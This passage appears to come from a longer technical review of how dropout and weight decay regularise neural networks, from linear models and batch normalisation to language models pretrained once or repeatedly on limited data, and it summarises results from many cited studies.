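Dropout adds random noise to the activations, whereas weight decay and fixed-norm optimisers act on the size of the weights. In a linear model, this noise has the same average effect as an L2 penalty. The correspondence is looser in deep networks, where the benefit of dropout depends heavily on the amount of training data. Most of the evidence concerns whether a network needs dropout to reach its best result.

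### The average penalty in linear regression

Suppose dropout acts on the inputs of a linear model that predicts w·x. The random zeroing and rescaling keep the average of each feature at xⱼ but give it a variance of xⱼ²p/(1 − p). The features drop out independently, so the variance of the prediction is the sum of these variances, each multiplied by wⱼ². The average squared error of a random prediction is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Averaged over the random masks, the training loss is therefore

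squared error on the training set + [p/(1 − p)] × Σⱼ wⱼ²‖xⱼ‖²

where ‖xⱼ‖² is the sum of the squared values of feature j over all training examples. Srivastava and colleagues give the same result. The second term is an L2 penalty that falls more heavily on the weights of large features. Its factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at p = 0.1, 0.43 at p = 0.3 and 1 at p = 0.5.

Take the earlier model with one training example, the input (3, 4) with the answer 25. With p = 0.5 the average loss is

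(25 − 3w₁ − 4w₂)² + 9w₁² + 16w₂²

With dropout at p = 0.5, the expected loss is lowest at weights of about (2.78, 2.08). Each feature then contributes 8.3 to the prediction, which is 16.7 instead of the target of 25. With p = 0.1, the best weights are about (3.95, 2.96) and the prediction is 23.7. An ordinary L2 penalty would keep the weights in the ratio 3 to 4, whereas dropout makes the two contributions equal.

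Dropout also favours predictions that draw on many features. If d features contribute equally to a prediction of 25, the penalty at p = 0.5 is 625/d, which is 312.5 for two features and 0.625 for a thousand.

In linear models, dropout is equivalent to an l2 penalty only for the average loss. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024), in *Dropout Regularization Versus l2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, studied the weights that gradient descent reaches with random masks and found a subtler relationship between the two. They also describe a simplified variant of dropout that has no regularising effect and converges to the ordinary least-squares fit.

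### Classification and rare features

For logistic regression the penalty also depends on how confident the model is. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, derive the approximation

½ × [p/(1 − p)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²

where xᵢⱼ is feature j of example i and qᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the positive class. The factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, so confident predictions add about 25 times less. A feature adds nothing on examples where it is zero. A rare word that settles the topic of the few documents containing it can therefore have a large weight at little cost, while weight decay would shrink it like any other.

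Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. They trained on 75 examples and tuned both dropout and an L2 penalty. Among test examples with an active useful feature, dropout classified 73% correctly and the L2 penalty 66%. Over the whole test set, the two methods classified only 55% and 53% correctly. But *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) constructs some data sources that provably suit dropout better than an L2 penalty, and others that suit the L2 penalty better.

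### Co-adaptation and the counterexamples

Srivastava and colleagues argue that dropout regularises deep networks by reducing co-adaptation between units. In ordinary training, each unit adjusts to all the others, so some end up correcting others' mistakes. These corrections can fit the training data but fail on new data. Under dropout, each unit has to be useful alongside many different combinations of other units.

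*Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting* compares two networks with 256 hidden units, trained to reconstruct handwritten digits. With dropout of 0.5, individual units responded to edges, strokes and spots, while without it no unit seemed to detect anything meaningful alone. But both networks reconstructed test images about equally well, so the cleaner features did not measurably improve generalisation on that task.

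Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, found that dropout can also create dependence between units. Their task has two examples, one where every input is 0 and the answer is 0, and one where every input is 1 and the answer is 1. Adding up the inputs solves it without negative weights. But dropout of 0.5 makes the sum noisy, because the number of surviving inputs varies from step to step. With 20 inputs, 10 survive on average, give or take about 2.

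A layer with negative weights can remove most of this noise. For example, unit 1 can respond if input 1 survives, unit 2 if input 2 survives and input 1 does not, and so on. Exactly one unit then responds, unless dropout removes all 20 inputs, which happens about once in a million steps. Helmbold and Long prove that with more than 18 inputs and wide enough layers, every network that minimises the average dropout loss has at least one negative weight. They say this is arguably a form of co-adaptation.

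They also show that dropout need not act as a penalty. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and every weight equal to 1. On the input (1, −1) with a target of 8, it outputs 0, for a squared error of 64. With dropout of 0.5 on the inputs and hidden units, the output is sometimes 4 or 8, and the average squared error falls to 54. The dropout penalty here is therefore −10, whereas an L2 penalty can never be negative.

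Two more of their results show differences between dropout and weight decay. Doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the dropout loss unchanged but changes the L2 penalty. In a family of networks that produce large outputs from small weights, the dropout penalty grows exponentially with depth, while the L2 penalty grows far more slowly. These theorems concern the minimum of the average squared-error loss and do not show how much such cases matter in ordinary training.

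Dropout and weight decay are more alike in networks with a single hidden layer. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) cites several proofs that averaging out the dropout noise in these networks gives a nuclear-norm penalty, the same one that weight decay produces in matrix factorisation. But this penalty may fade in wide networks. In the idealised infinitely wide networks studied in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025), it survives only when the learning rate is very small and the keep probability shrinks in proportion to 1/width.

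### The changed objective and the added noise

Dropout changes the expected loss, as in the linear case, and also adds noise to the updates, because each step uses only one random mask per example. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated these effects by averaging the loss over k masks at each step. This leaves the expected loss unchanged but divides the variance of the dropout noise by k.

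They trained recurrent language models on two small text datasets, Penn Treebank (about 890,000 tokens) and WikiText-2 (2.1 million). Validation perplexity got worse as k rose, so the noise was helping generalisation. Adding artificial noise of the right size to the k = 4 runs restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

They then replaced dropout altogether, using a penalty in place of the changed objective. The penalty is on how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its hidden activations, with most weight on words to which the model gives intermediate probability. The table shows the best validation perplexity on Penn Treebank.

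| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| Tuned L2 penalty | 112.0 |
| Replacement penalty only | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Replacement penalty and artificial noise | 73.0 |

The penalty alone accounted for about 70% of the gain from dropout, measured in loss. The L2 penalty recovered little of that gain, so dropout was not a substitute for weight decay here.

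The noise mattered less with more data. On WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens, a transformer reached a perplexity of 29.5 without regularisation, 23.4 with ordinary dropout and 23.1 with four masks per example. Averaging over the four masks removed most of the noise without raising perplexity, but these models still needed dropout for their best result, because its changed objective lowered the loss by about 0.23.

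### The first gains on images

Srivastava and colleagues reported lower error with dropout on every data set they tried. The table shows some of their results as test error.

| Data set | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, with an L2 penalty | 1.62% | 1.25% |
| Street View house numbers | 3.95% | 2.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.98% | 12.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 37.20% |
| Speech sounds (TIMIT) | 23.4% | 21.8% |
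| News articles (Reuters) | 31.05% | 29.62% |

The CIFAR runs had no data augmentation, and these networks predate batch normalisation. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet competition is dropout's best-known success, but it is weaker evidence because the comparison with rivals does not separate the effect of dropout from that of the rest of the network. An average of five AlexNet networks had a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the best rival.

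The gain also depended on the amount of data. On random subsets of MNIST, dropout did not help with 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise them despite the noise. With more images, the benefit grew and then declined. Srivastava and colleagues attributed the small improvement on news articles to the size of that data set, which has more than 200,000 training examples. Their dropout networks also took two to three times as long to train.

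### The conflict with batch normalisation

After 2015 the leading image classifiers used batch normalisation, and many of them did best without dropout. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, trace the conflict to a mismatch between training and testing. During training, a batch normalisation layer keeps a running average of the variance of its inputs, and at test time it divides by that stored figure. Dropout raises the variance in training and is off at test time. If a unit's activation has mean c and variance v, its variance in training is

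(c² + v)/(1 − p) − c²

Suppose an activation has mean 1 and variance 1, and dropout zeroes half the activations and doubles the rest during training. The activation's variance is then 3 during training but 1 at test time. A batch normalisation layer after the dropout uses the training variance at test time, so it divides by too large a number, and the error can build up through later layers. The best published results for ResNet, ResNeXt and DenseNet came without dropout.

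Wide residual networks were an exception because they place dropout before a convolutional layer that sums over many channels, and the variance mismatch shrinks as the number of channels grows. Li, Chen and colleagues found that dropout usually helped other networks too if it came after the last batch normalisation layer. In *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) instead recomputed the stored variances with dropout off after training, and set records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without data augmentation.

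The mismatch may also explain why, in Hernández-García and König's experiments, dropout alone helped All-CNN only when the network had no batch normalisation. Strong augmentation could also replace dropout in those experiments, so by then batch normalisation and augmentation provided much of the regularisation that dropout had provided on images. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, stores no averages from training and so avoids the mismatch.

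### Dropout early in training

As training sets grew, engineers lowered the dropout rate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, note that early image classifiers used 0.5 or more, while vision transformers used 0.1 on ImageNet and none on a collection of 300 million images. In their own tests on subsets of ImageNet, the best rate fell as the data grew or the model shrank, and in some cases reached zero.

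They then tried using dropout only in an early part of training. The table shows results for ViT-T, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet.

| Use of dropout | Test accuracy | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Early only | 74.3% | 3.394 |

Ordinary dropout lowered ViT-T's accuracy on ImageNet by 6 points. Early dropout raised it by 0.4 points, which is small but larger than the typical spread between random seeds (0.14). Early dropout also lowered the training loss, so the gain came from better optimisation. ViT-T has several times more parameters than ImageNet has training images, which makes it overparameterised by the simple count, but it was underfitting.

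Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to the direction of the gradients. For about the first 1,000 steps, dropout made each batch's gradient agree more closely with the gradient over the whole training set, but afterwards it reduced that agreement. Consistent with this explanation, the gain nearly disappeared with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already accurate.

Early dropout did not help the larger ViT-B, which tends to overfit, but stochastic depth, a relative of dropout, did. Accuracy was 77.0% without stochastic depth, 81.6% with it throughout training, and 82.3% when it started only after 50 epochs. The larger network therefore needed stochastic depth for its best result, but not at the start of training.

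### Language models trained on one pass

Dropout rates also fell in language models. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) lists rates of up to 0.3 for the original transformer of 2017 and 0.1 for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, whereas LLaMA's developers (2023) reported no dropout. One-pass training leaves almost no generalisation gap to close, so the dropout penalty only moves the training objective away from the loss on new text, which developers want to minimise.

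In theory, however, dropout could still help in one-pass training. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, analysed two-layer networks that see a fresh example at every step and learn to imitate a smaller network. Without dropout, two hidden units that train on the same examples pick up similar errors, which add up. With dropout, they often train on different examples, and their errors partly cancel. For two units imitating one at a learning rate of 1, their formula for early training gives a best dropout rate of 0.09 with exact labels, 0.23 with label noise of standard deviation 0.3, and 0.66 with a standard deviation of 1. Too much dropout stops the units from specialising in different parts of the task.

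Liu, Bauer and Manning tested the question on real text. They trained two kinds of model:

- BERT models, which fill in missing words, on a sample of 10 billion tokens of web text, with dropout of 0 or 0.1. (The main text calls the model BERT-base, the appendix BERT-Large.)
- Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next token, on a large mixed collection of text with duplicates removed. They compared no dropout with dropout of 0.3, and added a rate of 0.15 for the larger model.

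They also trained Pythia models with early dropout, switching it off after 35% of the steps. All models used AdamW with its usual regularisation, so they differed only in dropout.

They measured every model's loss on held-out text from the same source. They also tested the Pythia models on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, where the model should give the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They fine-tuned the BERT models on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, and on MNLI, the sentence-pair task that Sagawa and colleagues also used.

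Models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text and higher scores on BLiMP, SQuAD and, marginally, MNLI. Dropout harmed the 1.4-billion-parameter model less at a rate of 0.15 than at 0.3. Early dropout was also worse than none. One editing method (MEND) changed facts more easily in BERT models trained without dropout, but a second (ReFT) showed no significant difference.

The main result fits what we would expect when there is no generalisation gap, and it held for two kinds of model. But the paper shows the scores only as curves, so the size of the loss is hard to state. It also gives the length of the Pythia runs as 1.5 million steps in one place and roughly 220,000 in another, and its largest model is small by current standards.

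Liu, Bauer and Manning's test of early dropout is less conclusive than their test of ordinary dropout, because they tried only one cut-off point and did not tune the rate for early use. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the benefit in ViT-T depended strongly on the rate, and they chose each model's rate from several candidates. Stopping dropout sooner or using a lower rate might work better, but the gain on images was under half a point even after tuning.

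### Where dropout is still used

Dropout is still used mainly where a network trains on limited data many times over. Liu, Xu and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples. Recipes for vision transformers still included stochastic depth in 2026. In language models, the dropout rate can rise again when training repeats the same text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports this for rates of 0.1 to 0.3 in the feed-forward layers.

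Some of dropout's clearest early gains came on small data sets. On a genetics task with 2,932 training examples, Srivastava and colleagues trained dropout networks with thousands of hidden units, which scored 567 bits on a measure of prediction quality, compared with 440 for an ordinary network with early stopping. A Bayesian neural network, which averages over many possible weight settings, scored higher still, at 623, but such networks are slow to train and hard to scale up.

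Fine-tuning is the other common case, because the data sets are small and training usually makes several passes over them. Liu, Bauer and Manning kept dropout on when they fine-tuned BERT, at 0.1 for two epochs on SQuAD and 0.15 for three epochs on MNLI, even for models pretrained without it. They did not compare fine-tuning with and without dropout, so their advice to remove it applies only to pretraining.

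Direct comparisons exist for much older networks. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had first learned from unlabelled data, and dropout cut the error on MNIST from 0.96% to 0.79% in one case and from 1.18% to 0.92% in another. On speech, it cut the error of a four-layer network from 22.7% to 19.7%. The learning rate had to be lower than for a network starting from random weights, or the noise from dropout erased what the network had learned in pretraining.

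These gains may not carry over to language models. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, BERT memorised MNLI despite its standard dropout. A tuned ablation comparing dropout with early stopping and a lower learning rate would be needed to tell whether dropout still improves a large language model's accuracy after fine-tuning on a small data set.

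## Language models trained repeatedly on limited data

A language model that trains many times on the same text can memorise it, so weight decay may have to limit overfitting as well as control the step size. Interest in repeated training comes from a growing shortage of text. *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year.

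### Overfitting at the usual decay strength

Kim and colleagues fixed the corpus at 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on compute. Their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, or 7 per unique token, which is 140 times the Chinchilla ratio of one parameter per 20 tokens.

They first followed standard practice, using AdamW with λ = 0.1 and tuning the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Training for more epochs lowered the validation loss at first, but past a certain point it rose while the training loss kept falling. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the best validation loss by less than 0.1, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The best validation loss with this recipe was 3.75.

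Models can generalise from repeated text without an explicit regulariser. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens without weight decay or dropout. After 32 epochs, only the two largest did worse than after a single epoch. But larger models reached their lowest loss sooner, after about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters and about 4 at 2 billion. When the corpus grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed, so the larger models reached their lowest loss sooner because they had less data per parameter, not because of their size itself.

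### Retuning weight decay for each model size

Kim and colleagues then tuned λ, from 0 (no decay) to 6.4, together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The table shows the best settings. Its last column shows the result of applying Bergsma and colleagues' rule for one-pass training to the same runs, counting repeated tokens as new.

| Parameters | Parameters per unique token | Best epochs at λ = 0.1 | Best λ | Best epochs at that λ | λ from the one-pass rule |
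|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.75 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.13 |
| 300 million | 1.5 | 8 | 1.6 | 16 | 0.09 |
| 600 million | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.27 |
| 1.4 billion | 7 | 4 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.18 |

With these settings the loss fell at every increase in size, and closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The projected loss for an infinitely large model is therefore 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. This projection goes only slightly beyond the measurements, since the formula already gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match their 1.4-billion-parameter model.

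Early stopping cannot replace strong decay here. The standard recipe already used the best number of epochs for each size, with a learning-rate schedule fitted to that length, and still did worse by about 0.3. But early stopping did better than a strong L2 penalty in adversarial training and in group DRO on images.

The strength of weight decay has to change with model size. When Kim and colleagues used the best λ for the smallest model (0.8) at every size, larger models were no longer always better. When they fixed the number of epochs at 16 instead, performance stopped improving at a much smaller model size. This fits the linear theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which a penalty removes double descent only if its strength is tuned for each model size.

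The best decay strengths are 6 to 18 times those that the one-pass rule gives. The rule comes from models with at least 20 tokens per parameter, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is too large to put down to that alone. It suggests that strong decay has an effect that helps under repetition but isn't needed in one-pass training, most plausibly limiting memorisation. The experiments do not establish the mechanism, because strong decay also makes the weights turn faster at each step. D'Angelo and colleagues had tried to reproduce the benefit of decay in one-pass training by changing the learning rate alone, but Kim and colleagues did not try this under repetition.

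One weakness of the comparison is that the largest model had 16 layers, while the 600-million-parameter model had 24. The largest model's poor result at λ = 0.1 may therefore be partly due to its shape. The researchers noticed this late and think it matters little, because tuning the weight decay seemed to correct for it.

### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. When trained on the same 200 million tokens, ensembles did better than any single model.

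| Training recipe | Validation loss | Measured or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model at λ = 0.1 | 3.75 | measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model, tuned decay | 3.57 | measured |
| One infinitely large model, tuned decay | 3.43 | projected |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 | measured |
| One 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text from those eight | 3.36 | measured |
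| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | projected |

Repeating the runs with three random seeds changed the projected limits by up to 0.02, which is small compared with the differences in the table.

Models in an ensemble did best with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as a single model. With these settings each model overfits slightly, but averaging their outputs presumably cancels part of what each has memorised. So even when data is limited, the amount of weight decay a model needs depends on whether it will be used alone or in an ensemble.

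The distilled model in the fifth row learned from a mixture of the real corpus and text the ensemble generated. A 300-million-parameter model trained the same way, but with a single teacher of its own size, matched the projected limit of 3.43. Adding generated text to the real corpus can therefore improve a small model as much as increasing its size without limit is projected to.

### The same training run with and without repetition

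In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on either 96 billion unique tokens once or 1 billion unique tokens 96 times. In each setting, they compared training with and without weight decay.

The one-pass model gained nothing from weight decay and converged faster without it. In the repeated-data run, removing weight decay made both the validation loss and the benchmark scores much worse. Both runs used the same total number of tokens, so a longer training run cannot explain the difference.

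The first half of the result may hold only for these settings, because other one-pass ablations found that weight decay lowers the loss. The second half compares models after a fixed 96 epochs, when a model of this size trained without decay would normally be long past its best point. In Chai and Xiong's runs on 1 billion tokens, models of this size did best after about 4 or 5 epochs. The experiment shows how much damage decay prevents in a long run, but it overstates how much worse a model would be if an engineer removed decay and also stopped training early.

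Ni and colleagues ran the same comparison on diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens anywhere in a passage. The ordinary models above are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it. Removing weight decay did little harm to the diffusion model even after 96 epochs, although keeping it gave slightly better final results. In all four comparisons the weights grew larger without decay, which is a risk in bfloat16 arithmetic.

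### Diffusion models and masked inputs

Several teams had reported that diffusion models beat autoregressive ones on small corpora. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) suspected that the autoregressive models did worse because they had too little weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, they trained both kinds on 100 million tokens of web text. The table gives the validation loss at 257 million parameters.

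| Model | λ = 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

With strong decay, the autoregressive model's loss went from 0.28 above the diffusion model's to slightly below it, and the two kinds of model were also close at 140 and 664 million parameters. This lead means little, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on that model's true loss. The autoregressive model's drop from 3.88 to 3.42 was not due to decay alone, because its learning rate and number of epochs were also retuned. The diffusion model used the same λ and kept default values for everything else.

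Masking might still help an autoregressive model that already has enough decay. To test this, Xu and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

loss on the text + c × loss on a copy with random tokens masked

In both terms of the loss, the model predicts the next token of the original text, and the constant c sets the weight of the second term. The share of masked tokens varies at random from passage to passage. Masked-input regularisation needs an extra pass through the network for each training batch but changes nothing when the finished model generates text.

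Adding masking to strong weight decay lowered the loss for all five model sizes and every random seed. The gain was about 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On a corpus of mostly computer code, the gains were 0.008 to 0.020 without any retuning. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text. This is good evidence that masking gives a small benefit beyond that of strong decay.

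The benchmark results are less convincing. The largest reported gain was on yes-or-no reading questions, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. Random guessing would get 50% right, so the baseline was worse than chance and the masked model was barely better than chance.

Across 20 combinations of model size and corpus size, the best weight decay coefficient λ was always much larger than 0.1. One combination was a 72-million-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens, or more than five tokens per parameter. Strong decay can therefore help a model that is not overparameterised, provided that training repeats the data.

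### Dropout returns

*To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) compared the common regularisers on repeated text before the work on strong decay. It used T5 models, which read a passage with gaps and write the missing words. A base-size model trained once on 34 billion tokens filled in 64.6% of masked tokens correctly. A model given the same amount of training on 134 million tokens, each seen 256 times, reached 61.7%. After fine-tuning on questions about a passage, its exact-match score was 79.9, compared with 82.4 for the first model.

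Only dropout clearly reduced this loss. It also worked when Xue and colleagues switched it on after a few epochs, which kept early learning fast. A small vision transformer benefited instead from early dropout, but the two findings are compatible, because dropout helped the vision transformer fit its data, whereas here it limits memorisation that starts later. Larger models needed their own dropout rate. Xue and colleagues found that other regularisers did little, but this may reflect the strengths they tried, since the weight decay strengths that later proved best were far above the usual ones.

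*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* compares dropout and weight decay in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. With weight decay of λ = 0.1 and no dropout, validation loss began to rise after about 28 epochs. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.1 | 46.8% |
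| Autoregressive, randomly masked inputs | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, λ = 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Dropout beat weight decay here, but accuracy improved steadily as weight decay increased to 0.5, the strongest setting tested, so stronger decay might have closed the gap. The effect of dropout also depended on where it was applied. In the attention layers, a rate of 0.1 stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved benchmark scores. In the feed-forward layers, 0.5 was the only rate tested that was too high.

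These results are the opposite of what Liu, Bauer and Manning found for one-pass pretraining, where dropout was harmful. They do not show whether dropout adds anything once weight decay is strong enough. Kim and colleagues expected that it would, but did not tune dropout.

### Changing the text between epochs

Image classifiers could do without weight decay and dropout when they had strong augmentation. Text has no obvious equivalent of mirroring a photograph, since small changes to a sentence can alter its meaning. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several substitutes for image augmentation by training a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens, or 2 parameters per token.

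| Augmentation | Lowest validation loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Mask 15% of input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Predict half of the passages from right to left | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |

Combining right-to-left prediction, prediction further ahead and a lower rate of random replacement gave 3.805, a substantial gain of 0.21. Each method in the table also moved the best stopping point later. Chen and colleagues suggest that random replacement works better than masking because the model has to identify which tokens are wrong.

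These models used a weight decay of λ = 0.033, about a twenty-fourth of the strength that Kim and colleagues found best for a model of the same size on a larger corpus. The experiment therefore shows that augmentation can reduce overfitting when decay is weak, but not that it can replace strong decay. Masking gave a gain of 0.105 here but at most about 0.03 when added to strong decay in Xu and colleagues' runs, which suggests that the benefits of masking and decay overlap.

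Another option is to split the same text into different tokens in each epoch. Chai and Xiong tested this on a 45-million-parameter model without weight decay or dropout, by randomly skipping some of the steps that join characters into longer tokens. Random splitting raised the loss by 0.021 bits per byte of text with one epoch and 0.010 with four, but lowered it by 0.022 with eight and 0.154 with sixteen. Dropout also raises the loss when the training data are fresh and lowers it only after many repeats.

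### Batch size and the order of repeats

The optimiser itself can limit overfitting. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens and retuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for each batch size. The best loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. Batches of 16 reached a lower training loss than batches of 64 but a higher validation loss. Min attributes the advantage of 64 over 512 to the noise in small-batch gradients. This explanation is unproven, because attempts to give large batches the same benefit, including adding structured noise to the gradients, brought no clear or consistent gain.

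The importance of weight decay also depended on batch size. Tuning λ was important with batches of 512, but with batches of 64, the strength that was best after one epoch, 0.3, remained best for the whole run. Kim and colleagues also used batches of 64 but found λ = 1.6 best for a model with the same 1.5 parameters per token.

Part of the conflict may come from the order of the data. Kim and colleagues showed their models identical batches in the same order in every epoch, while Min reshuffled them. When Min kept the order fixed, the best loss rose from 2.977 to 3.011 with small batches and from 3.124 to 3.205 with large ones. Cutting the documents into new sequences in each epoch gave lower losses than reshuffling, at 2.971 and 3.064. Strong weight decay may therefore partly compensate for a lack of variety in the batches. The two studies also used different corpora and learning-rate schedules,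 so only a direct test could show whether this is right.

Explicit regularisation still improved Min's best recipe. Applying weight decay to the embedding matrices, which many recipes exempt, and sharing one matrix between input and output lowered the loss from 2.971 to 2.946 at the smaller batch size. The best stopping point moved from 24 to 32 epochs.

The spacing of repeats also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed each part of the corpus many times in a row instead of returning to it once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) repeated 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics and mixed in varying amounts of web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems peaked after about 30 epochs with 0.05 billion tokens of web text per epoch, and after about 175 epochs with 0.8 billion. They argue that repeating a passage is useful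 only after the model has had time to forget it. But the added web text also gave the model more unique data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of spacing.

### Continuing from a pretrained model

Strong weight decay did not help when Kim and colleagues took a finished 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Smaller batches raised its average score on three benchmarks from 30.6% to 34.5%, and repeating the data raised it to 35.8%. Decay may not have helped because it pulls the weights towards zero, and therefore away from what the model has already learned.

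Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* that language models trained repeatedly on limited data still overfit. When they continued training on the same 100 million tokens of mathematics, accuracy peaked after about 50 epochs and then fell sharply. Loss stayed near zero on tokens that were easy to predict and rose on the hard ones. Their remedy masks only easily predicted input tokens, and more of them as training goes on. It did better than weight decay and ordinary dropout on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

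### An open benchmark

NanoGPT Slowrun is a public competition to train language models on limited data. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute, and the lowest validation loss wins. According to qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), the leading entry in March 2026 was an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totalling 18 billion parameters. It matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens, ten times as much text. Each member had 18 parameters per token, well beyond the range that Kim and colleagues tested. The comparison covers the whole training recipe, so it does not isolate the effect of weight decay or dropout.

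### Gaps in the evidence

Most of these models had at most 2 billion parameters and trained on at most 3 billion unique tokens. Commercial models are far larger, and repeating data does not necessarily make them overparameterised. Min considers a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, or about 143 tokens per parameter, and estimates that training it to near its best stopping point could take more than 20 years. A developer would stop much sooner, possibly before overfitting begins.

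The researchers also held the corpus fixed, whereas developers can add new or generated text, or repeat only their best data. Zuo and colleagues note that the developers of OLMo 3 limited repeated material to between four and seven passes. Kim and colleagues found that strong decay was best after 8 to 16 passes, but it is unclear how strong it should be when only part of a corpus repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of decay itself. The researchers trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0, with up to 15 repeats and every other setting held constant. Chai and Xiong cite this work as showing that decay reduces the harm from repetition. But testing only two strengths cannot identify the best one, and the constant settings may favour one of the two.

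Few experiments have directly tested strong implicit alternatives to weight decay. Min's results show that small batches and reshuffled data can reduce the need to retune λ, but the best runs still used decay. Most of the augmentation experiments used weak decay or none. It would be especially useful to test the fixed-norm optimisers that match tuned decay in one-pass training on heavily repeated text. If they also matched λ = 1.6 or 3.2 there, the benefit of strong decay would come from the size of the steps, whereas if they overfitted, it would have to come from limiting what the model can memorise.
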